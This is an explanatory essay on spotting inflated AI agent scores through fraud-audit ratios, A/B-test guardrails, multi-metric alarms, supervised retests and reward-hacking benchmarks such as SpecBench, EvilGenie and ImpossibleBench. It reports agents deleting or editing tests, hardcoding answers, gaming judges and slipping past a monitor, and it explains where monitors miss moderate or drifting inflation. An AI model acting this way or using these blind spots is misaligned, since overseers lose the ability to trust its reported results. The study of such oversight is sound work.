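Walker (2021), in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, compared nine ways of ranking American public companies by their risk of fraud. The simplest ranked companies by their sales growth over four years. Walker tested the methods on each year from 1993 to 2012 and retrained the machine-learning models over time, leaving a gap between the training data and the test year because frauds take time to come to light. The sample contained 825 cases in which the SEC later took action. Flagging a tenth of the companies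 at random would have caught about 83 of them.

| Method | Cases caught in the riskiest 10% | Cases caught in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on many financial ratios | 190 | 27 |
| F-score | 180 | 27 |
| Sales growth alone | 175 | 14 |
| M-score | 123 | 18 |

A list anyone could make in a spreadsheet did about as well as the best models at the 10% level. Whether machine learning can do much better is in dispute. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* (2025) moves from detecting past misstatements to forecasting future ones.

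So it is reasonable to look more closely at unusual success without assuming that something is wrong. Only about 2.3% of the companies in the fastest-growing tenth were in the SEC's records for that year, compared with 1.1% of all companies. Very fast growth therefore roughly doubled the odds of fraud, but more than 97% of these fast-growing companies were not known to have done anything wrong. An overseer who sees unusual success should first do a quick check, such as rerunning the agent's work on clean tests, and investigate in depth only the agents that fail it.

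Extreme growth indicated fraud less reliably than high growth did. In the top 1%, the growth list caught half as many cases as the F-score, and in the ten years after 2002 it caught only one. The fastest-growing companies may include many small ones that really are multiplying their sales. Managers who invent sales can also choose how many to invent, and they have reason to avoid growth rates that nobody would believe. An agent that overwrites its grader has no such reason to limit its score. If agents learned to inflate their scores only moderately, those scores would be harder to distinguish from honest ones, as the fraudulent companies' growth rates are.

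### Why auditors make some checks unpredictable

All these comparisons become less useful when the people being checked know about them in advance and can arrange a fraud around them. International auditing standards and the American standards for public companies therefore require auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. An auditor might arrive unannounced, visit different sites from last year, or test accounts that would normally be too small to matter.

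Suppose a company has 20 warehouses and has recorded stock that doesn't exist at five of the smaller ones. An auditor who counts the stock at the three largest every year will never find the fraud. An auditor who picks three at random has a good chance of visiting at least one of the five:

1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18) ≈ 0.60

Both auditors make three visits, so the second is more likely to find the false stock only because of the choice of sites. If all the false stock were at one warehouse, the second auditor's chance of finding it would be only 15%, so choosing sites unpredictably works best against fraud that is spread across many sites.

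If developers always check the same things and keep the versions that pass, they will tend to keep versions that misbehave elsewhere, even if the AI system doesn't know what gets checked or when. An overseer can counter this by choosing at random which runs to examine in full and by varying which files and outcomes to inspect. This protection wears off if developers use the results of these checks to retrain the system.

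### Making the same comparisons for an AI agent

An overseer of the coding agent whose pass rate rose from 70% to 90% could adapt each of the auditors' comparisons.

| What an auditor compares | What the overseer could compare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with cash flow | Bugs the agent marks as fixed with bugs that customers confirm as fixed | Many customers never reply |
| Revenue growth with staff or floor space | The rise in fixes with the amount of product code changed, from a log the agent can't edit | A better agent may need smaller changes |
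| A company's growth with its industry's | The agent's gain with other agents' gains on the same bug reports | The others may cheat too, or the agent may really be better |
| Soft assets with total assets | The part of the score that depends on files the agent can edit with the whole score | It shows an opportunity to cheat, not cheating |
| Falling profitability with the need for new finance | The difficulty of the tasks with the score the agent needs for release | Honest agents face the same pressure |
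| This year's figures with last year's | The new version with the old one | The old version may have cheated already |

The first of these comparisons is easier in accounting because a false sale leaves an unpaid invoice in the books, which managers eventually have to explain. A false test result leaves no such outstanding item, but the overseer can create one by keeping each repair on an open list until a customer or an independent test confirms it. A growing backlog of unconfirmed repairs would then correspond to rising receivables.

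Most of these comparisons would miss a real gain that comes from harmful behavior. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river earns real profit and cash, so comparing the two figures would not reveal the dumping.

The published error rates don't carry over directly to AI, because researchers only know about the frauds that the SEC pursued. Dechow and colleagues point out that the SEC has a limited budget and picks cases with strong evidence, often after the company has corrected its accounts or a whistleblower has come forward. It may also favor cases where the stock price collapsed, because investors' losses are easier to identify. High share prices at fast-growing companies have further to fall, so sales growth may partly predict which frauds the SEC pursues. Some false alarms may also be undiscovered frauds, in which case the true false-alarm rates would be lower than the published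 ones. Nobody knows the recall for undiscovered frauds.

Labeled cases are also scarce and slow to arrive in accounting. Walker's 825 cases cover 20 years, and the SEC typically acted about four years after the year in question. Companies publish full accounts once a year, and nobody can rerun a company's year under different conditions. An AI developer can run an agent thousands of times in a day, repeat the same task with one change, and plant flaws to produce labeled examples of cheating, as Efroni did. An overseer can therefore measure new cutoffs on the system itself instead of borrowing the accountants' cutoffs.

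Inputs that describe motives are the hardest to apply to AI systems. Managers commit fraud to raise money, protect a share price or keep their jobs, and the fear of prison limits how far most of them go. A model can learn to exploit a test because training rewarded the result, without a prior crisis or any attempt at concealment. Signs of pressure may therefore be less useful to an overseer than to an auditor. Simple comparisons with outside figures may work better on a model that isn't hiding anything, at least until training starts to reward it for passing them.

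## Reading several metrics together

A company that runs a website can compute hundreds of metrics within hours, whereas a fraud auditor has a limited set of published figures each year. The company can also make a fair comparison with an *A/B test*, in which it splits users at random into two groups, shows one group a change, and measures both. During one such test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave one group very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a great success.

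Bing users who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads were now more relevant than the surrounding results. The extra queries were an inflated gain, since nobody got better answers. The extra revenue was real, but it was a harmful gain because Bing earned it by making its product worse.

### Splitting a total into its parts

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split monthly queries into three factors:

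queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users isn't useful for judging a change, because the experiment's design fixes the size of each group. Queries per session should fall if people find their answers faster, but it also falls when they give up, so a drop is good only if they finished what they came to do. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments.

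Suppose someone uses Bing in 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. A bug then worsens the results, so the person needs 2.2 queries per session, and the total rises by 10% to 22. If the person later gets fed up and cuts back to 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19.8, which is lower than before the bug. Anyone who relied on the total in the first month would have been misled, but the rise in queries per session was already a warning.

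The same approach works for the coding agent. A manager might count the bug reports that the agent closes each month. That count is the number of different bugs multiplied by the average number of times the agent closes each one. With 100 bugs and good repairs, the agent closes 100 reports. If 30 of the repairs fail, customers report those bugs again, and the agent closes 130 reports. Closures per bug should stay close to one.

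### When the harm takes two weeks to appear

Sessions per user can also mislead if the experiment is short. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a test in which Microsoft deliberately made search results worse. For 47 days, about half of the 2.2 million users in the test got results from an older, less accurate ranking algorithm.

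In the group with worse results, sessions per user rose for the first three days, so anyone judging the change by that metric at that point would have approved it. Sessions per user then gradually fell, but the fall became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Queries per session, however, rose by over 2% on the first day, and the share of queries that led to a page where the user stayed for more than 30 seconds dropped immediately.

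Song and colleagues then looked at about 5,000 people in each group who had made searches that the old algorithm handled especially badly. Those who got the bad results eventually had up to 20% fewer daily sessions. Their click-through rate fell at first but later recovered to about normal, because they had switched to easy searches, such as typing the name of a site they already knew. A coding agent's approval rate could recover in the same way if its users stopped giving it difficult bugs.

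The researchers also tried to predict whether a frequent user would search more or less the following week. Past session counts alone did about as well as chance. A model with 60 inputs, including clicks and session length, was right 72% of the time. So how well people's searches were going predicted whether they would keep coming back better than how often they had come back so far.

### Guardrail metrics

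A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not worsen while a team improves its primary metric. Bing used user engagement as a guardrail when it tested ads with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site, which were meant to raise revenue per user. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, reports that the links raised revenue but hurt the user metrics, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing then showed fewer ads per query. The revised version had no net effect on users and still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year. Without the guardrail, Bing would probably have launched the first version.

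Guardrails are also useful when a change helps one team but harms another, as with the coding agent that deletes other people's files. InfoQ (2021) describes a system at Airbnb that aims to stop teams from launching changes that improve their own metrics but harm those of other teams. At Spotify, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025 with a standard set of guardrails. Spotify attaches the required guardrails to the screen itself, so teams can't accidentally leave them out.

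Someone has to decide how much worsening to tolerate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rule Spotify uses. In its example, a team wants people to play more music but doesn't want podcast listening to suffer. Podcast minutes are the guardrail metric, and the team sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest fall it will accept. To pass, the experiment has to show that any fall is smaller than the margin. Spotify separately runs a deterioration test, which raises an alarm if there is good evidence that a metric has fallen at all.

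The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose the margin is 1% and a large experiment estimates that podcast listening fell by 0.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0.1% to 0.7%. The guardrail passes because the whole range is within the margin, but the deterioration test flags a decline because the range excludes zero. Now suppose a small experiment gives the same estimate with a range from a 2.4% fall to a 1.6% rise. The deterioration test does not flag a decline, but the guardrail fails because the true fall could easily be more than 1%.

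Most alerts on AI systems work like the deterioration test, so they don't fire when there is too little data. If an agent deletes someone else's files in 5% of its runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 test runs will contain no deletions. To rule out a 5% deletion rate, an overseer needs about 60 runs without a deletion, which an agent with that rate would produce less than 5% of the time.

### Gains that look too good

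Twyman's law, named after the media researcher Tony Twyman, is the rule that "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". It works because large measurement errors are usually more common than large real changes.

Kohavi reports in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that, across thousands of experiments at Bing, the effects on sessions per user averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A reported improvement of 2.0% would therefore be eight standard deviations from the average, and a bug in the data would be a much more likely explanation than a real effect of that size.

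Many such bugs show up in a count unrelated to the idea under test, such as the number of users in each group. In *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment that should have split its users evenly but put 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Although the difference is small, an even split would produce one at least that large only about two times in a million, so the system would declare the result invalid. This check has exposed problems in many experiments whose results at first looked very good or very bad.

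An overseer of the coding agent can check the number of tests along with the pass rate. Suppose the agent passes 70 of 100 tests and then deletes 22 of the 30 it fails. It now passes 70 of 78, so its pass rate has risen from 70% to about 90% even though it fixed nothing. Checking that the grader ran all 100 tests would catch this, but it would miss an agent that rewrote the tests instead.

Some surprising gains are real. A simple change to ad titles that Bing had rated a low priority was worth over $100 million a year.

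### Metrics that stop moving together

At the companies Kohavi and colleagues describe, data scientists look closely at an experiment if two metrics that normally rise and fall together move in opposite directions. The *Mahalanobis distance* quantifies this idea by measuring how unusual a set of readings is, given how the metrics normally vary together.

Suppose an overseer has two metrics for each version of the coding agent, its pass rate and the number of repairs that customers confirm. The overseer standardizes both, so that 0 is the average for past versions and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Call the standardized pass rate x and the confirmed repairs y, and let their correlation be r. The squared distance is:

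D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

If the metrics are jointly normal, 99.9% of ordinary versions have a squared distance below 13.8, so the overseer sets the alarm there. With a correlation of 0.8, three new versions might give these results:

| Pass rate | Confirmed repairs | Squared distance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 4.4 | No |
| +2 | −1 | 22.8 | Yes |
| +4 | +4 | 17.8 | Yes |

The version at (+2, −1) sets off the alarm even though neither reading is extreme. About one version in 20 is at least two standard deviations from average on any given metric, and about one in three is at least one. It is the combination that is strange. Rearranging the formula shows why:

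D² = x² + (y − rx)² / (1 − r²)

The first term measures how unusual the pass rate is. The second measures how far confirmed repairs are from the value the pass rate predicts. With a pass rate of +2, we expect confirmed repairs of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The actual value of −1 is 2.6 below that, or 4.3 standard deviations.

The version at (+4, +4) also sets off the alarm, though it could be a real breakthrough. Nearly all of its distance comes from the first term, which is 16. The second is only 1.8 because confirmed repairs rose about as much as expected. An overseer who wants to avoid flagging breakthroughs can base the alarm on the second term alone. This follows Holmström's principle that a signal is useful only for the information it adds beyond output.

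But an alarm on the second term also lets through any inflated gain that raises both metrics, which can happen if their errors aren't independent. Neither version of the alarm would catch the agent that deletes another team's files.

### Drifting baselines and too many alarms

The distance depends on what the overseer counts as normal. Many monitors use a moving baseline, such as the average of the last ten weeks. If a metric rises by 0.3 standard deviations a week, it is never more than 1.65 standard deviations above that average, so an alarm set at 3 never goes off, even though the metric has risen by 6 after 20 weeks. A fixed baseline would have triggered the alarm, but it would also trigger it for every version of an agent that had genuinely improved that much. Keeping both baselines makes sense, with someone reviewing the fixed one from time to time.

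Guardrail metrics can drift in the same way. If each release reduces podcast listening by just under 1%, every release passes a 1% guardrail, but ten releases together reduce listening by almost 10%.

A baseline can also include versions that cheated. If earlier versions often raised the pass rate without raising confirmed repairs, the overseer might estimate the correlation as 0.3 instead of 0.8. With the same standardized readings, the version at (+2, −1) would then have a squared distance of only 6.8 and would not trigger the alarm. The overseer should therefore build the baseline from versions that someone has checked, or use an estimation method that gives less weight to outliers.

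Adding metrics covers more kinds of harm but produces more false alarms. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft compute over 1,000 metrics for each experiment. If they flagged every metric with a p-value below 0.05, a change with no effect would set off about 50 alarms. Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging success by one or a few key metrics and paying attention to the others only if their p-values fall below a much stricter threshold, such as 0.001, which would leave about one false alarm. When Airbnb automated its checks, it also worried that false positives would slow down experiments by forcing teams to restart them.

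Combining all the metrics into one Mahalanobis distance doesn't solve this. For 1,000 metrics, the overseer would have to estimate about 500,000 variances and covariances, and few AI developers have enough past versions for that. The method is more practical for a handful of metrics that the overseer understands well.

Guardrails with a non-inferiority margin have the opposite problem, because each one added makes a harmless change more likely to be rejected. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a team can add more of them without making each test stricter, since a harmful change is accepted only if it passes them all. But if a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. A company that wants many guardrails therefore needs larger experiments.

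### Sudden changes as agents grow more capable

All of these methods compare new behavior with old behavior. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how quickly old behavior can stop being a guide to new behavior. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger neural networks.

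In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that is joining a highway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop the car before it merges, so the other drivers don't have to brake. This raises the average speed, but the average journey takes longer because the stopped car is stuck.

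True performance fell in five of the nine cases as the agents became more capable, and in four of them the behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions*. A developer who had extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected steady progress. Checking that the reward was correlated with the true goal wouldn't have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most cases, even among agents that were exploiting the reward.

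Pan and colleagues then proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets a trusted agent, which people have verified as acceptable, and an unknown one. As the unknown agent runs, the detector compares that agent's likely actions with the trusted agent's likely actions in the same situation. It uses either the average or the range of the differences as a suspicion score. Pan and colleagues measured the differences with two standard formulas, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. The table gives the AUC for each detector.

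| Flaw in the reward | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: too little weight on one goal | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging: speed instead of journey time | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck: too little weight on one goal | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID-19: political cost ignored | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

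Every detector did little better than chance on at least one task, and none was best on every task, so an overseer who doesn't know which flaw to expect has no good way to choose between them. The samples were also tiny. The bottleneck task had 12 agents, nine of them bad, so an AUC of 0.89 means the detector correctly ranked 24 of the 27 pairs of one good and one bad agent. The detectors also share the problem of the version at (+4, +4), because an agent much better than the trusted one will behave differently from it too.

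Pan and colleagues suggested that developers could train agents to avoid behavior that a detector flags, but warned that the agents might then learn to fool the detector. Some later work looks for particular kinds of misbehavior instead of any unfamiliar behavior. Efroni uses planted flaws to look for cheating, and a 2025 study of persuasion looks for deception.

### Measuring the harm directly

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played 20 audience members, who compared two messages at a time and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience chose. One of their two methods also trained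 the models to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o measured harm by comparing each message with its source, such as the product description, and flagging particular problems. The table shows results for the method that used comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Type of harm | Before | After |
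|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in most cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts also became more common.

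The gains carried over to people, at least in sales. El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches, one from the trained Llama model and one from the untrained model. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Retesting the model on a human audience would therefore have confirmed that it had improved.

Some of the increases in harm are too small to rely on. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so misrepresentation for Llama rose from about 23 pitches to about 27. The rise in disinformation for Qwen, from about 17 posts to about 49, is much more convincing. The paper's abstract also pairs some gains with harm figures from a different training run, so the table matches each gain with the harm figures from the same run.

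The size of the gain is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by two-fifths. Llama gained 2.4 points on social media while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou also repeated the study with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. The gains were about as large or larger, and populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

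An overseer with only the win rates could not have told which of these models had become more deceptive. Adding sales, clicks or audience ratings to a joint monitor wouldn't have helped much, because a persuasive lie can raise all of them, as a better honest pitch would. The overseer has to check the pitch's claims against the facts about the product, just as it needs an alert on deleted files to catch the coding agent's deletions.

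A direct measure can still miss harmful messages. El and Zou checked each of GPT-4o's five tests against human judgments of 20 messages. Four of the tests matched the human judgments on 18 of the 20, but the test for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten messages that people considered harmful. Unsafe encouragement can be indirect and sound supportive, so it is harder to recognize than a false claim about a watch case.

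## Retesting to see whether a gain is real

Comparing metrics can show that a gain looks strange, but not whether it is real. To find out, an overseer can repeat the measurement in conditions where the suspected exploit can't work and see how much of the gain remains. If the coding agent may have edited the test files, grading its code with a clean copy is enough. If the agent may have written code that fits only the tests it could see, a clean copy won't help, and the overseer needs a *held-out test* that the system has neither seen nor been optimized against.

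Suppose the overseer writes held-out tests for the same bugs and runs both versions of the agent on them.

| Version | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| New | 90% | 67% | 23 points |

The new version scores 90 on the visible tests and 67 on the held-out ones, a gap of 23 points. The old version already had a gap of 8 points, perhaps because the held-out tests are harder, so only 15 points of the gap are new. The agent gained 20 points on the visible tests and 5 on the held-out ones, so a quarter of the gain carried over. An overseer who retested only the new version would have attributed the whole 23-point gap to the agent, including the 8 points that may come from harder tests.

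Even a high scorer that didn't cheat tends to do a little worse on a retest, because picking the top scores favors lucky ones. To learn how large a drop is normal, the overseer has to retest some high scorers that nobody suspects. Two economists did this in Chicago's public schools.

### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

Pupils in Chicago took a multiple-choice exam in reading and math every spring. Low scores could put a school on probation and send pupils to summer school. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for classes where teachers or administrators had raised the scores by cheating, for example by altering answer sheets. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, and combined two indicators of cheating.

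One indicator is a jump in scores that later vanishes. Altering an answer sheet teaches the pupils nothing, so their scores should fall back when they move to an honest class. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils gained this year, and again by how much the same pupils gained the next year:

jump score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.05)², or about 1.81. If a talented teacher lifts a class to 0.95 and its pupils make ordinary progress the next year, ranking 0.50, the class scores about 1.15.

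The other indicator is a suspicious pattern of answers. It combines four measures:

- an unlikely block of identical answers from several pupils
- answers that are unusually similar across the whole exam
- answers that are very similar on some questions but not on others
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Neither indicator is good evidence alone. Class averages vary a lot from year to year, so scores in some honest classes will rise sharply and fall back by chance. Pupils may give similar answers because their teacher spent longer on certain topics. But the two indicators are almost unrelated in honest classes, so few honest classes should be extreme on both.

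If the indicators were unrelated, 25 of every 10,000 honest classes would be in the top 5% on both. With that cutoff, Jacob and Levitt estimated that 110 of every 10,000 classes (1.1%) cheated on any one exam section. Roughly four in five of the classes in the top 5% on both indicators would then be cases of cheating. Their estimates of the share of classes that cheated on at least one of the four sections ranged from 3.4% to 5.6%, depending on the cutoffs. They concluded that serious cheating affected at least 4–5% of classes a year.

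They call this a minimum because their method misses many cases. When they tested it by altering answers themselves, it caught only 4% of cases with three consecutive answers changed for a quarter of a class, and fewer than 60% even with six answers changed for half the class. If the class had done badly to begin with, the false answers often didn't raise its scores enough to look unusual.

### The supervised retest

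The head of Chicago's schools read this work and invited the economists to help choose classes for a retest in spring 2002. The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so the economists had to judge classes by the size of the gain and the answer patterns. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave the pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes.

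The table shows the gain over the previous year and the change between the exam and the retest. Scores are in the exam's standard units, and a typical pupil gains about 15 units a year. The figures for the randomly chosen classes combine reading and math.

| Classes retested | Reading gain | Change on retest | Math gain | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers (51) | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
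| Suspicious answers only (21) | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip (4) | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested | Not retested |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers (17) | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random (24) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

In math, the most suspicious classes had gained 30.0 and the unsuspected high-gaining ones 28.8, so the size of the gain barely distinguished them. On the retest, the suspicious classes lost more than three times as much as the unsuspected ones. In reading, the suspicious classes kept a gain of 12.6, below the city average of 14.3, so their results were no longer exceptional. The small fall in the randomly chosen classes suggests how much of the suspicious classes' decline had ordinary causes, such as pupils trying less hard because staff had told them that the retest wouldn't affect them.

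Retesting only the most impressive results would have missed the 21 classes with suspicious answers but no large gain. Their reported progress was close to normal. On the retest, their reading gain fell to 7.8, about half a year's progress, so the altered answers had probably been hiding poor teaching.

The retest also showed which warning signs had been useful. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 more points than other classes. Blocks of identical answers predicted an extra loss of only 3 or 4 points, even though they look more incriminating.

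The math results were less clear than the reading results. The suspicious classes still had an above-average gain of 19.3 after the retest. Jacob and Levitt think choosing classes partly by their large gains brought in some that had really improved. An overseer who retests AI agents because their scores rose suddenly should likewise expect some of them to have really improved.

### Visible and held-out tests for coding agents

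*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison of visible and held-out tests into a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, as many times as needed. The held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. In the database task, for instance, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification already requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

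Agents got near-perfect scores on the visible tests in most settings. Their held-out scores varied much more. In one database run, an agent passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. It had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. (The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points.)

OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a more blatant case when it had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up answers in the table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The automated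 search discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

The gap tended to be larger on larger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more visible tests had mixed results. When the visible tests included combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

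The paper calls the gap between visible and held-out test scores a measure of reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare in its case studies. Most gaps came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together, or that failed on unusual inputs. One of the clearest examples is a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, outside the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the tests used in its development never checked. A large gap shows that the visible score is too high, but separating hacking from unintentional failure takes further work.

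An earlier version of the study used a different kind of retest. Agents sped up small pieces of code for graphics chips, and the researchers then put each piece into a full AI training run to see if the run got faster. In 73.8% of cases, the piece was faster on its own but the training run was not. The gap between success on the isolated test and success in real use widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8 after 100. An overseer who stops at the first retest could therefore miss an exploit that the agent finds later.

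### When a judge does better than held-out tests

Held-out tests were less useful in a study of smaller problems. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem, the researchers held back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten. They compared the held-out results with the verdicts of AI judges, which read the problem and the agent's final code.

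Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. The researchers reviewed them and classed seven as reward hacking, three as shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four as honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three other shortcuts, written by Anthropic's Claude Code, passed every held-out test.

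On the problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a judge, raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Adding the held-out tests barely improved detection. The evidence is thin because the judges' results rest on only 12 bad solutions and the researchers didn't review every unflagged solution. A revision in May 2026 added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Hacking rates fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models but showed no significant trend across all the models. The researchers screened these additional runs with only a judge and a check for edited test files.

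The two studies used different kinds of held-out tests, which may explain much of the disagreement. EvilGenie's tests were a random sample of the same test cases, so they mainly exposed agents that had memorized answers. SpecBench's held-out tests covered things the visible tests never checked. A retest is most useful when it differs from the original in the way that matters to users. Contest solutions are also short, so a judge can read them more easily than a program with tens of thousands of lines.

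### Tests that an honest agent can't pass

An agent can fail a held-out test for several reasons, so someone has to interpret the failure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making the tests contradict the written task. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, and to stop and report the problem if a test is flawed. An agent that passes has therefore broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

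They made 349 such tasks from bugs in real software projects and 103 from contest problems. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks but only 2.9% of the contest problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that detected the test, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer. GPT-5 once created an object that would compare as equal to any piece of text.

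Small changes in the setup had large effects on cheating. On contest problems with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On the software version of these problems, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could hand the task to a person and stop. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. An overseer should therefore measure cheating under the instructions and permissions the agent will have when deployed.

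Because every pass was a known violation, Zhong and colleagues could also measure how many an AI monitor caught. Claude models caught 86–89% on the contest problems and 42–65% on the software tasks. One agent got past the monitor by claiming that its code kept an old feature working. EvilGenie's good results with judges may not carry over to large projects.

Gabor and colleagues object that an agent that corrects a faulty test may be doing what its user would want. Zhong and colleagues explicitly forbade this, so passing that way still breaks the rules, but not every agent that does it is trying to deceive. The benchmark measures how often an agent cheats when it cannot succeed honestly, not how much of its ordinary score is inflated. Its published rates are for models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the newer models in Gray Swan's tracker.

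### Changing features that should not matter

Some work has no tests to hide. If an AI judge scores summaries, a model may learn that bullet points and headers raise its score. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, remove or rearrange such features, keep the meaning, and have the judge score the text again. Separately, they reword the text or extract its main points and keep the layout. They then calculate:

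G = F / (F + C)

F is how much the score falls when the layout changes, and C is how much it falls when the content changes. A high G suggests that the score came from the layout.

In one pair of examples, the judge gave two texts almost the same score, 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. For the text that people liked, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was about 0.35. For the other, F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, because the score rose when the wording changed. G was then about 1.6. (The paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, which is true only if neither value is negative.)

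The full detector combines this test with other signals. On 1,200 human-labeled examples, the paper reports that the detector caught 78.6% of the gamed ones and that 74.2% of its alarms were correct. Those figures are identical to the results for the best of its eight combinations of task and judge. Averaged across all eight, it caught about 76% of gamed examples, and about 72% of its alarms were correct. The false-alarm rate was 6.2%, and about 17% of the examples were gamed. If only 2% of a model's answers were gamed, about one alarm in five would be correct.

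The same approach works in simulations, where the researchers slightly change the physics. An agent that relied on a bug in the simulator should lose its high score, and one that learned the task should keep most of it. Over 2,156 episodes, recall was 81.7% and 78.4% of alarms were correct.

The method depends on changing one thing at a time. When a layout edit failed the automatic checks for preserving meaning, the false-alarm rate rose to 18.3%. Rewording is also a problem because a good paraphrase should hardly change the score of an honest summary, so C can be small for good work as well as bad.

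### Harmful gains survive a retest

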